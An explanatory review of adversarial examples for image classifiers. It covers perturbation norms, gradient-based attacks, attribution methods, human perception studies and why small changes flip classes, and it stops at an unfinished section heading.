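# Robustness of explanations to adversarial examples

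## What are adversarial examples and explanations?

An adversarial example is an input that has been changed too slightly for a person to notice, but enough for a classifier to put it in a different class from the original. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the usual example, in which a network correctly labels a picture "panda" but mislabels a second picture that looks identical to the human eye. In this field, an explanation is a description of what a particular classification depended on, such as a map of the pixels that counted most towards "panda". Anyone who relies on such a map has reason to ask how likely a near-identical picture is to get another label, and whether and how the map would change if it did.

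### Classifiers and margins

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. The input is a list of numbers called features, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image or the value in each column of a table. Most image classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with many internal numbers (parameters) that training adjusts. A network computes one score per class and outputs the class with the highest score. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the common arrangement, in which a last step called softmax turns the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1 and that people read as probabilities. Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so it does not change the predicted class.

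The margin is the gap between the highest score and the runner-up. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, write it as follows for an input x that the classifier puts in class k:

q(x) = fₖ(x) − max fⱼ(x), taking the maximum over all classes j other than k

Here fⱼ(x) is the score for class j. When the margin is zero, two classes tie, and the inputs where this happens form the decision boundary. Some authors also use "margin" for the distance from an input to the nearest point on that boundary; *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) distinguishes the two. Multiplying every score by ten makes the gap in scores ten times larger but doesn't move the boundary. A large gap in scores therefore protects an input only if the scores change slowly as the input moves.

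### What counts as a small change

A perturbation is the difference between an altered input and the original. To call one small, we need a norm, a rule for measuring its size. Carlini and Wagner list the three in common use:

- L0 counts how many features changed.
- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- L∞ ("L-infinity") is the largest change to any one feature.

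Take a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Turning one black pixel white is a change of size 1 under the L0, L2 and L∞ norms. Brightening all 10,000 pixels by 0.01 is a change of size 10,000 under L0, 1 under L2 and 0.01 under L∞. So a white speck and a faint overall brightening are equally large under L2. Carlini and Wagner decline to name a best norm because they say none of the three matches human perception perfectly.

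The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest perturbation allowed under the chosen norm, and the neighbourhood of an input is everything within that budget. A budget can be interpreted only with its norm and scale. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) let each pixel change by up to 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they allowed 8 on a 0-to-255 scale, or about 0.03 on the 0-to-1 scale. A budget can also be too large to be interesting. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale can turn any image into the same uniform grey.

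With these pieces the definition is short. Let h(x) be the class that the classifier gives to x, and suppose it is correct. An adversarial example is an input x′ with

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and h(x′) ≠ h(x).

### A changed class and a wrong class

This definition asks whether the class changed, which is not quite the same as asking whether the new class is wrong. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions in circulation, often left implicit. Write c(x) for the true class of x:

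- Prediction change: h(x′) ≠ h(x). The classifier's answer differs from its earlier answer.
- Corrupted instance: h(x′) ≠ c(x). The answer differs from the true class of the original.
- Error region: h(x′) ≠ c(x′). The answer differs from the true class of the altered input itself.

Only the error-region definition guarantees that the classifier makes a mistake. All three definitions agree when the classifier labels the original correctly and no perturbation within the budget changes the true class. It is usually safe to assume both conditions for photographs and a tiny ε, but either can fail. Carlini and Wagner note that if a classifier is only 80% accurate, an attacker needs to change nothing for 20% of inputs. The definition above starts from a correctly classified original because counting those inputs as successful attacks would confuse ordinary error with fragility.

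The other condition fails when the perturbation budget is large. With enough added ink, a handwritten 3 becomes a genuine 8, and a classifier that still answers "3" is wrong. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls this an "invariance-based" adversarial example. A search for changed predictions will never find one. Researchers mostly accept this limitation because it is hard to measure whether predictions on perturbed inputs are correct. As *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) observes, those inputs are usually unlabelled.

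### How an attack follows the gradient

People were deliberately fooling classifiers long before neural networks dominated image recognition. By 2004, spammers were adding innocuous words to their messages to get past spam filters. The term "adversarial example" came later, when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined it in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* for slightly altered images that neural networks misclassify. For an image x and a wrong class l, they looked for the perturbation with the smallest L2 norm that would make the network put the image in class l, while keeping every pixel within its legal range. Solving this exactly is hard, so they approximated the solution with a general-purpose optimiser. For every image they tried on every network they studied, this produced an adversarial example that was hard to tell from the original by eye.

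They also compared these perturbations with random noise. On handwritten digits, distortions of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise about sixteen times larger, with a standard deviation of 1, made the digits hardly readable but still left 51% of them correctly classified. The direction of the perturbation evidently matters far more than its size.

A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow optimisation with a single step. The step uses the loss, J(x, y), a number that is large when the network gives the true class y a low probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written ∇ₓJ, lists for each feature how fast the loss rises as that feature increases. Training holds the data fixed and adjusts the parameters to bring the loss down. The attack holds the parameters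 fixed and adjusts the input to push the loss up:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

The step moves every feature by the full budget, in whichever direction raises the loss. If the loss were a linear function of the input, no other perturbation in the L∞ neighbourhood would raise it more. For logistic regression, a simple classifier that computes one weighted sum of the features, the step is also the worst possible perturbation in that neighbourhood. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on a logistic regression classifier trained to tell 3s from 7s, and a budget of 0.25 per pixel raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

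Neural networks are not straight-line functions, so the gradient at the starting point can be a poor guide further out. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore took many small steps of size α, recomputing the gradient each time and clipping the result back into the neighbourhood whenever it strayed outside:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)))

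They moved each pixel by 1 on the 0-to-255 scale at every step, and their rule sets ten steps for a budget of 8. Mądry and colleagues start the same procedure from a random point in the neighbourhood and call it projected gradient descent.

Extra steps made the attack more effective against a CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had hardened by adversarial training, which means training a network on adversarial examples made against it as it learns. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Its accuracy was 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps and 45.8% against twenty. All three attacks had the same perturbation budget, so the differences between them came from better search.

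Measurements that rely on an attack can miss adversarial examples. A successful attack proves that one exists, but a failed attack is only weak evidence that none does, and Kurakin and colleagues say that none of their methods is guaranteed to work. Defensive distillation, for example, had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's stronger attacks then succeeded on 100% of images. More reassuringly, Mądry and colleagues restarted their attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This suggests that repeated steps get close to the highest loss that a gradient search can find, though it can't rule out an isolated point with higher loss that gradients don't lead to.

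None of this is a solved problem. Zhang and colleagues, writing in October 2026, still describe the classifiers deployed in safety-critical services as vulnerable.

### The main ways of explaining a classification

Many explanations are feature attributions, which score each input feature by importance. The simplest is the gradient map. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) compute the gradient of a class's score with respect to the pixels and display its size at each pixel. They motivate this with a linear score, whose gradient is its list of weights. For a network, the gradient gives the weights of the best linear approximation near the image. They interpret the map as showing which pixels need to change least to affect the score most. An attacker needs the same information, and the one-step attack gets it with nearly the same calculation, using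 the loss instead of the score.

Gradients have a blind spot. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, consider a function of one feature that rises from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 from there on. At the value 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient map gives the feature no importance, even though the output depends on nothing else. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a neutral baseline input z, such as a black image, and adds up the gradients along the straight line from z to x:

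IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − zᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(z + t(x − z))/∂xᵢ dt

In the one-feature case with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. The average gradient is ½ and the feature changes by 2, so the attribution is ½ × 2 = 1, which equals the full change in the output. Integrated gradients always add up to F(x) − F(z), the output at the input x minus the output at the baseline z.

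SHAP borrows the Shapley value, a rule economists use to share costs. It switches the features from baseline values to their actual values one at a time, records how much each switch changes the output, and averages these changes over every possible order. With many features there are too many orders to compute, so practical versions sample or take shortcuts. SHAP and integrated gradients can disagree even on tiny problems. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, the function is min(x₁, x₂), the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients credit the whole output to x₁, while the Shapley value splits it equally between x₁ and x₂. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer over the other is "somewhat subjective".

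For image networks, Grad-CAM weights each grid of activity in a late layer by how strongly the class score responds to it, then adds the weighted grids into a coarse heat map of the image. LIME treats the classifier as a black box. It makes many altered copies of the input, records the classifier's output for each, and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to these outputs, giving the most weight to the copies nearest the original. The simple model's coefficients are the explanation. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have produced a different class, rather than giving importance scores. An example is "with an income 2,000 higher, the bank would have approved the loan".

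### A worked example with two features

Suppose a classifier takes an input with two features, a and b, and computes the score 3a − 2b. It outputs "yes" when the score is positive and "no" otherwise. At (0.5, 0.6) the score is 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3, so the class is "yes". If we fix the score for "no" at zero, the margin is also 0.3.

The gradient of the score is (3, −2), so an attacker who lowers a and raises b, each by the full budget ε, reduces the score by 3ε + 2ε = 5ε. Any budget above 0.06 can change the class. With ε = 0.07, the input becomes (0.43, 0.67) and the score is 1.29 − 1.34 = −0.05. More steps within the same budget would not lower the score further, because the gradient is the same everywhere.

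| | Original (0.5, 0.6) | Altered (0.43, 0.67) |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.3 | −0.05 |
| Class | yes | no |
| Gradient | (3, −2) | (3, −2) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | (1.5, −1.2) | (1.29, −1.34) |
| Counterfactual, changing a only | "no" if a were below 0.4 | "yes" if a were above about 0.447 |

The gradient explanation is the same at both points, even though the model assigns them different classes. Integrated gradients change slightly, and b replaces a as the larger contributor. Whether the attack changed the explanation therefore depends on the explanation method and on how large a difference counts as a change.

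The robustness of an explanation matters more because people apply it beyond the single input it was computed for. Ras, van Gerven and Haselager (2018), in *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning*, distinguish the engineers who use explanations to debug a network from the owners, end users and people affected by a decision, who ask how a particular outcome came about. They write that the aim for these lay users is to strengthen trust that the system "is not (or will not be)" in conflict with their values. This is a stated aim, not a finding about how users behave, but "will not be" also covers future cases. A doctor who sees the suspicious region highlighted on one scan will expect a second, indistinguishable scan to get the same diagnosis for the same reason, but a map computed from the first scan alone cannot guarantee this.

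## Why do people not notice the change?

People may fail to see a change, or they may see it and take it for harmless noise. Researchers call both cases "imperceptible", but they test for them differently. In a detection test, people say whether an image looks altered, or whether two images are the same. In a labelling test, they say what the image shows. If a photo of a panda were slightly grainy, people would notice the grain in a detection test but still answer "panda" in a labelling test.

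The formal definition of an adversarial example only limits the size of the perturbation, known as the perturbation budget. It doesn't require that people fail to notice the change. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) defends this choice, arguing that if adversarial examples had to be imperceptible, nobody could ever make one that fools a person. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether people notice changes within a given budget.

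### What a budget means in brightness

Most image files store the red, green and blue brightness of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255. A budget of 2/255 lets each number move by two steps, or 0.8% of the full range. A budget of 8/255 allows eight steps, or 3.1%, so a mid-grey value of 128 can end up anywhere from 120 to 136. In the panda example, no value moves by a full step, so an ordinary 8-bit image file could not store the difference, as Elsayed and colleagues point out.

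Such changes are hard to see partly because the eye resolves fine detail only in roughly the central five degrees of view. The image's texture matters too, because fur or gravel hides a faint speckle that would stand out against a clear sky. *VIP* (2025) reports that perturbations are most visible in flat, uniform regions, and *Hide and Seek* (2022) found high detection rates for most attacks on images with a simple foreground and a clean background.

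### How often people spot it

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, showed 330 people bird photographs one at a time and asked whether each was perturbed. Everyone saw ten photographs in five versions: the original, and attacked copies at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. People mostly missed the smallest perturbations, but caught a majority at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that 8/255, the usual budget in this field, may be too noticeable for a truly successful attack.

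Detection rates were much lower in other experiments at the same budget. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), people compared photographs of faces with altered copies. They did no better than chance at 4/255 and were right 60.8% of the time at 8/255. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), people who were looking for perturbations flagged only 27.4% of the altered images at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255. They also made more mistakes on the clean images at 8/255, which suggests that many were guessing.

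The choice of attack accounts for much of this spread. In *Hide and Seek*, people detected 75.9% of altered images on average across attacks, but the rate ranged from 23.3% for Carlini and Wagner's attack to 98.9% for the most conspicuous one. Carlini and Wagner's method searches for the smallest perturbation that works, whereas many others use the full perturbation budget. The claim that changes are imperceptible at 8/255 therefore holds for some attacks on some images, when viewers see the image without an explanation beside it.

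### Why equal norms can look different

A norm adds up the changes to each pixel and ignores how they are arranged. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) shows that a small norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike.

People can miss a change even when it is large by pixel-based measures. They barely notice a slight shift or rotation, for example, though it changes nearly every pixel. Sharif and colleagues give two examples from CIFAR-10, whose images have 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, or 3,072 values in total. The shifted and rotated copies differ from the originals in at least 3,010 of those values, with an L2 distance of at least 15.83 and an L∞ distance of at least 0.87. Faint noise that changes every value by 8/255, the most the standard budget allows, has an L2 distance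 of only 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.7. The L2 distances of the shifted and rotated copies are at least nine times as large.

Ghildyal and Liu (2022), in *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric*, tested how well people notice small image shifts. Thirty people judged whether pairs of 256 × 256 images were the same, knowing that there might be a shift. They answered "same" for 93.3% of identical pairs, 80.7% of pairs one pixel apart and 56.0% of pairs two pixels apart. Attackers can exploit changes that are large in norm but hard to see. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes an attack that slightly warps the image without changing its colours. People who saw an original and its warped copy side by side for two seconds picked the copy as more realistic in 47% of trials, where 50% would mean they couldn't tell them apart.

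A small norm also doesn't guarantee that people will still read an image correctly. Sharif and colleagues asked separate groups of people to label original images, ordinary adversarial examples, and images altered to mislead people too. Altering about 4% of the pixels in a handwritten digit, or some 31 of 784, reduced people's accuracy to 3%. Earlier attacks had used a similar L0 budget. Sharif and colleagues stress that those attacks may still have produced images that people read correctly, but that the budget didn't guarantee it.

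### Distances built to match perception

Structural similarity, or SSIM, compares two images patch by patch. For matching patches x and y with average brightness μ, variance σ² and covariance σₓᵧ, the score is

SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)]

where c₁ and c₂ are small constants that keep the division stable. Identical patches score 1. The formula captures the way texture hides noise. Suppose every pixel in a patch goes up or down by 8/255 at random, which adds a variance of about 0.001, and take the usual c₂ of 0.0009. On a perfectly flat patch the score drops to about 0.48. On a strongly textured patch, with a standard deviation of 0.2, it stays near 0.99. Every norm gives the two perturbations the same size.

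The other common measure, LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), uses a neural network. According to *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), it runs both images through an image classifier, rescales the activity in the classifier's internal layers to a standard length at each position, and measures the distance between the two sets of numbers. The weights on the different parts come from a large collection of human similarity judgements.

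Ghildyal and Liu scored these measures on triplets, each with a reference image and two distorted versions. People had said which version was closer to the reference. Ghildyal and Liu then shifted the distorted versions by one pixel and counted how often this changed which version a measure rated as closer.

| Measure | Agreement with people | Choices that flip after a one-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|
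| L2 | 62.9% | 3.6% |
| SSIM | 61.4% | 3.2% |
| LPIPS | 68.6% | 2.8% |
| Ghildyal and Liu's modified LPIPS | 70.5% | 0.6% |

No measure could reach 100% on this test, because people disagree with one another. If four people in five prefer one version, the best possible answer scores 80%. Still, SSIM does no better than plain L2, and the gain from LPIPS is modest.

Perceptual distances can reveal differences that a norm misses. *VeilLens* (2026) compares two attacks with the same budget of 8/255 and finds that one has 7.7 times the LPIPS distance of the other, because it alters 99.3% of the pixels while the other alters 61.3%. Perceptual distances can also replace the norm as the budget. In *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks*, Hameed and György (2021) limited their attack by SSIM and broke adversarially trained classifiers with images of better visual quality.

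But LPIPS is a neural network, so adversarial perturbations can fool it too. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) reports that perturbations people don't notice often change which of two images such a metric rates as closer to a reference. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019), a behavioural study, found that no pixel norm fits human perception, and neither do SSIM or distances inside a deep network. For now, the only sure way to find out whether people notice a change is to ask them.

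### Changes that sway people

People who don't notice a perturbation may still respond to it. Elsayed and colleagues tested this by showing 38 people photographs for only 63 or 71 milliseconds each. A burst of random patterns then cut off further processing, and the viewer pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". The perturbations had a maximum size of 32/255, large enough to see. The team built them to fool ten networks at once, each with an added layer that blurs the image roughly as the eye does.

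As a control, viewers also saw images with the same perturbation flipped upside down, which keeps the amount and texture of the noise but ruins its effect on networks. Of the 35 people who sorted cats from dogs, 29 were less accurate on adversarial images than on the originals, and 22 were less accurate on adversarial images than on the controls. In some trials neither answer was correct, for example when an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" appeared in a cat-or-dog session. People chose the targeted class in more than half of these trials, so the perturbation did more than degrade the image.

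Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit and cut the budget to between 2/255 and 16/255. In one experiment, 389 people saw two altered copies of the same photograph, for example of an omelette, with one copy pushed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". They were asked to choose the more cat-like copy in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like copy in others. At 2/255, they chose the copy pushed towards the named category in 52% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. A network that had not been used to make the perturbations did so in 85.3%. The bias in people was small but statistically reliable, and it grew with the budget.

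Earlier studies had conflicting results. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reported that people can anticipate the labels machines give to strange images, including ones that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributed much of that agreement to educated guesses from colour and other superficial features, and found that it fell to near chance under tighter controls. The omelette experiment is less open to this objection, because people answered differently about the same two images depending on the question. However, the question was odd, and people had to choose between near-identical pictures. When they only had to label single images, they made few errors even at 16/255, so a perturbation can bias a forced choice without changing what people would say the picture shows.

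### When the true class becomes unclear

There is evidence that some attacks within the standard budget do change what people say an image shows, which is a more serious problem for measuring robustness. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier that was right on 73.71% of 10,000 test images under attack at 8/255, a record at the time. They then showed the 2,629 images that fooled it to three team members and to GPT-4, a language model that also accepts images as input. They counted an image as valid if two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did with high confidence.

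By this rule, 727 images were invalid, about 7% of the whole test set. In 39% of those, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. A horse, for instance, had taken on the visible features of some other animal. The three people scored about 25 percentage points higher on the unaltered versions, so the images were not simply hard to begin with. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate human accuracy on the full attacked set at 90.46%, assuming that people would also have been right wherever the network was. Without the invalid images, the estimate is 96.46% for people and 79.49% for the network.

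Three raters from one laboratory are weak evidence for an exact figure, and CIFAR-10 images are tiny, but the mechanism is plausible. Perturbations made against ordinary networks tend to look like static. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks fooled people more easily when they targeted an adversarially trained network. As classifiers improve, a larger share of successful "attacks" may therefore change the image's true class. An explanation that changes with the class may then be accurate.

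Classifiers hardened against adversarial examples do not necessarily categorize images as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested four such classifiers on 1,008 images, each generated to make two of them confidently disagree. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each classifier matched people's choices about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%), while the majority view of other people predicted those choices with at least 85% accuracy. The design leads to an average near 50%, since exactly one of the two disagreeing classifiers matches each answer, but it would still have allowed one classifier to do much better than the others, and none did. Another 17 hardened classifiers, which were not used to make the images, agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the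 time. The images were not slight alterations of photographs, so the experiment tests where the class boundaries lie and provides little evidence about noticing small changes.

### Visible but unsuspicious changes

An attacker can sometimes use a change that people see but have no reason to question, such as a sticker on a road sign. Such a change is called inconspicuous, and its norm may be very large.

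*Adversarial Camouflage* (2020) describes an attack that disguises large perturbations as natural styles. In its user study, 130 people judged whether single images looked "natural and realistic". They accepted 80.7% of the camouflaged images and 77.3% of the images with small-norm noise, but only 19.0% of those with an adversarial patch, a bold printed square. The patch did badly because people were inspecting each image for realism. A driver passing a sign with a sticker on it is not checking whether the sign looks realistic, so how noticeable a change is depends on the viewer's task.

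When no norm limits the attack, researchers have to rely on human judgement alone, and they need to collect it carefully. *How Real Is Real?* (2024) proposes a standard online procedure. Participants first take a colour blindness test, because many of these attacks alter colours, and then a test of whether they understand what counts as a modification. The main part mixes 50 adversarial images with other images and includes six attention checks.

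### Text, tables and software

Norms suit images because pixel brightness varies almost continuously. Words can't be changed by such small amounts, and a reader sees every changed word. For text, researchers usually count the edited characters or replaced words and add a condition on meaning, such as allowing only words from a list of synonyms. The neighbourhood is then finite. A ten-word sentence with five synonyms for each word has 6¹⁰ versions, or about 60 million. But a listed synonym can still change the meaning. "Chilly" can replace "cold" in "a cold morning" but not in "a cold virus".

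In a table, each column has its own unit. In a plain L2 distance between two loan applications, a £10 difference in income counts for more than a nine-year difference in age. The usual remedy is to divide each change by the typical spread of its column. Some changes must also be ruled out, because the number of children has to be a whole number and monthly repayments have to agree with the size of the loan. Within those limits almost no value stands out, so a clerk has no reason to doubt an income of £29,600 that was £30,000 in the original.

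Perception hardly matters for software, because nobody reads a program file byte by byte. The natural limit is that the altered file must do the same thing when it runs, which researchers can check by running both files in an isolated environment. The size of the change is a poor guide to this, since changing one byte can crash a program, while adding ten thousand unused bytes to the end of the file may have no effect on how it runs.

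### Setting a budget from the data

Most budgets for images are conventions. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, offer a way to derive one from the dataset. Find the two inputs of different classes that lie closest together, and take half the distance between them:

r = ½ · min ‖x − x′‖, over all pairs x, x′ with different true classes

Neighbourhoods of radius r around inputs of different classes don't overlap, so no altered input has to belong to two classes at once. Yang and colleagues prove that a classifier can then be correct throughout these neighbourhoods by assigning each input to the class with the nearest member. An unaltered input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from any other. Moving it by less than r changes each of these distances by less than r, so its own class remains the nearest.

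They measured the smallest distances under L∞ in four sets of training images, on a 0-to-1 scale:

| Dataset | Usual budget | Smallest distance between classes | Half of it (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

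*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), which uses the idea in safety assessments, gives r as three to seven times the usual budget. That range matches the full distance between classes on the first three datasets. The radius on those datasets is only about 1.5 to 3.7 times the budget, which leaves less room on SVHN than the higher range suggests.

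A minimum is also sensitive to individual examples. The SVHN figure holds only after removing three of the 73,257 examples, including a duplicate image with two different labels that would have made r zero. Collecting more data can only lower the minimum distance.

More importantly, the method does not account for human perception. It allows a perturbation budget of 0.106 (about 27/255) for CIFAR-10, yet Bartoldson and colleagues found hundreds of images whose class had become unclear at 8/255. The two results are compatible because class separation measures only distances between images in the dataset. An attacked image of a horse can look like a deer and still be far, in pixel values, from every deer image in the dataset.

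Separation between classes also doesn't measure how hard they are to learn. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that an input can be far from every other class and even farther from the rest of its own class. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) compares variants of MNIST with equal distances between classes and finds that classifiers trained on them differ in robustness.

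A single perturbation budget also treats all inputs alike. Giraudon, Gripon and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an intrinsic definition of robustness for a classifier*, note that some inputs lie arbitrarily close to the boundaries of even a perfect classifier. A slight perturbation should change the class of a blurred animal that could be a cat or a dog, but not that of a clear portrait of a cat. They propose measuring a separate radius for each input and judging it against how difficult that input is to classify.

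## Why can a tiny change alter the class?

No single pixel matters much to an image classifier, so a change too small to see must either add up across many pixels or exploit a weakness in what the classifier has learned. Researchers have attributed this vulnerability to the number of input features, the position of the decision boundary, predictive patterns that people can't see, and the way networks store many features in few neurons.

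### Many small effects that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues begin with a linear classifier, which computes a score as a weighted sum of its input features. Suppose it has n features and weights of average magnitude m. If an attacker moves every feature by ε in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by ε × m × n. The L∞ size of the perturbation stays ε however many features there are.

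A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three brightness values per pixel, has 150,528 features. Suppose every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and the classifier labels an image "panda" whenever its score is above zero. The image has a score of 1, which is also its margin. The perturbation budget is 2/255, or about 0.0078 on the 0-to-1 scale.

The attacker lowers every value that has a positive weight and raises every value that has a negative one. Each change takes less than 0.0001 off the score, but they all push the same way:

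150,528 × 0.01 × 2/255 ≈ 11.8

The score drops from 1 to about −10.8, and the class changes. Less than a tenth of the budget, about a sixth of one brightness step, would have been enough.

Now suppose a coin flip decides whether each value goes up or down by 2/255. The perturbation is just as large under every norm, but its effects on the score mostly cancel. Their sum averages zero, with a standard deviation of

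√150,528 × 0.01 × 2/255 ≈ 0.03

To change the class, the sum would have to reach −1, which is 33 standard deviations away. Giraudon and colleagues bound this chance for linear classifiers under random noise, using a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality. For weights wᵢ it gives

P(class changes) ≤ exp(−margin² / (2ε² · Σwᵢ²)) ≈ e^−540

The true chance is slightly lower than e^−540, a decimal with 234 zeros after the point before any other digit. The class changes if about 54.2% of the values move the right way, but when coin flips decide the directions of all 150,528 values, the share that moves the right way almost never differs from 50% by more than half a percentage point.

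Adversarial examples can be extremely rare in the neighbourhood of an input and still be easy to find. Random noise would almost never produce one, which is why estimating such small probabilities takes special methods. An attacker can instead compute a single gradient, whose signs show which way to change each of the 150,528 input values.

Experiments on neural networks show the same contrast between random and aligned changes. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits, and it misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial examples from their one-step attack. Adversarial training reduced this error rate to 17.9%. Training on digits with random noise of the same size per pixel reduced it only to 86.2%, because random changes mostly cancel, so training on them gives little protection against aligned ones. Designers build neural networks from parts that are linear over wide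 ranges, which makes the networks easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that linear behaviour in many dimensions is enough to cause adversarial examples.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the score should also grow with the number of features. An image with fifty times as many pixels gives the attacker more pixels to change, but it also gives the classifier more evidence in the same proportion. To test this, they enlarged handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier on each version. In both cases, fooling the classifier on 99% of the digits took a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel.

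The margin explains the disagreement, because having many features is dangerous only when the margin is small compared with the combined size of the weights. In the worked example the margin is only 1, although the weights could produce scores in the hundreds. A score that small is typical when the weights match the image no better than chance. If the weights matched a difference that ran through the whole image, the margin would grow along with the attacker's power. Tanay and Griffin built such a case from images whose left half is random noise and whose right half is either black or white. A linear classifier learned to ignore the left half, and the only way to change its answer was to turn the right half grey, which anyone would notice.

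Evidence also suggests that networks are less linear than the argument assumes. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) describes a method that finds exactly where a network switches from one linear piece to another along a straight line. Lines in the attack direction crossed more pieces than lines in random directions. This rules out the literal claim that an image and its adversarial example share one linear piece. But the network's output can still change steadily in the same direction across many pieces, and a one-step attack would rarely succeed if it didn't.

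### How near the boundary lies

An input can be very close to the decision boundary and still keep its class under a lot of random noise. In the worked example, the shortest path from the image to the boundary has an L2 length of 0.26. The coin-flip perturbation is nearly twelve times as long, at 3.04, but it almost never crosses the boundary. This is because only one direction leads straight there, and in a space of 150,528 dimensions a random perturbation runs almost parallel to the boundary.

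Researchers have proposed different explanations for why the boundary passes so close to correctly classified images. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that tiny pockets of the wrong class lie close to almost every image but are too rare to turn up in a test set. Tanay and Griffin object that this doesn't explain how training would create the pockets. In their own explanation, which works even with a flat boundary, real images occupy a thin sheet within the space of all possible pixel values. The boundary can separate the classes perfectly where it crosses the sheet, yet lie at such a small angle to the sheet that it stays close to the images on both sides.

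Suppose images have two features, a and b, where a is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and b stays within 0.01 of zero in every real image. A classifier that uses the sign of a has its boundary at a distance of 1 from a typical image. A classifier that uses the sign of a + 20b makes the same decisions on all real images, because 20b never exceeds 0.2, but its boundary passes within 1/√(1 + 20²) ≈ 0.05 of a typical image. A small change that takes b outside its range in real images can therefore flip the class.

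Tanay and Griffin prove that a linear classifier's boundary can tilt like this almost without limit and without reducing the classifier's accuracy. In their experiments, the tilt was worst when the classifier overfitted, that is, learned accidental details of its training data. Stronger regularisation, which penalises large weights, reduced the tilt. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a related condition for linear classifiers: if the angle between the learned boundary and the true one is large, adversarial examples exist even when the classifier's margin is larger than the true margin.

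The geometry does not show whether a direction like b is an accident of training or holds information that helps to tell the classes apart.

### Predictive patterns that people can't see

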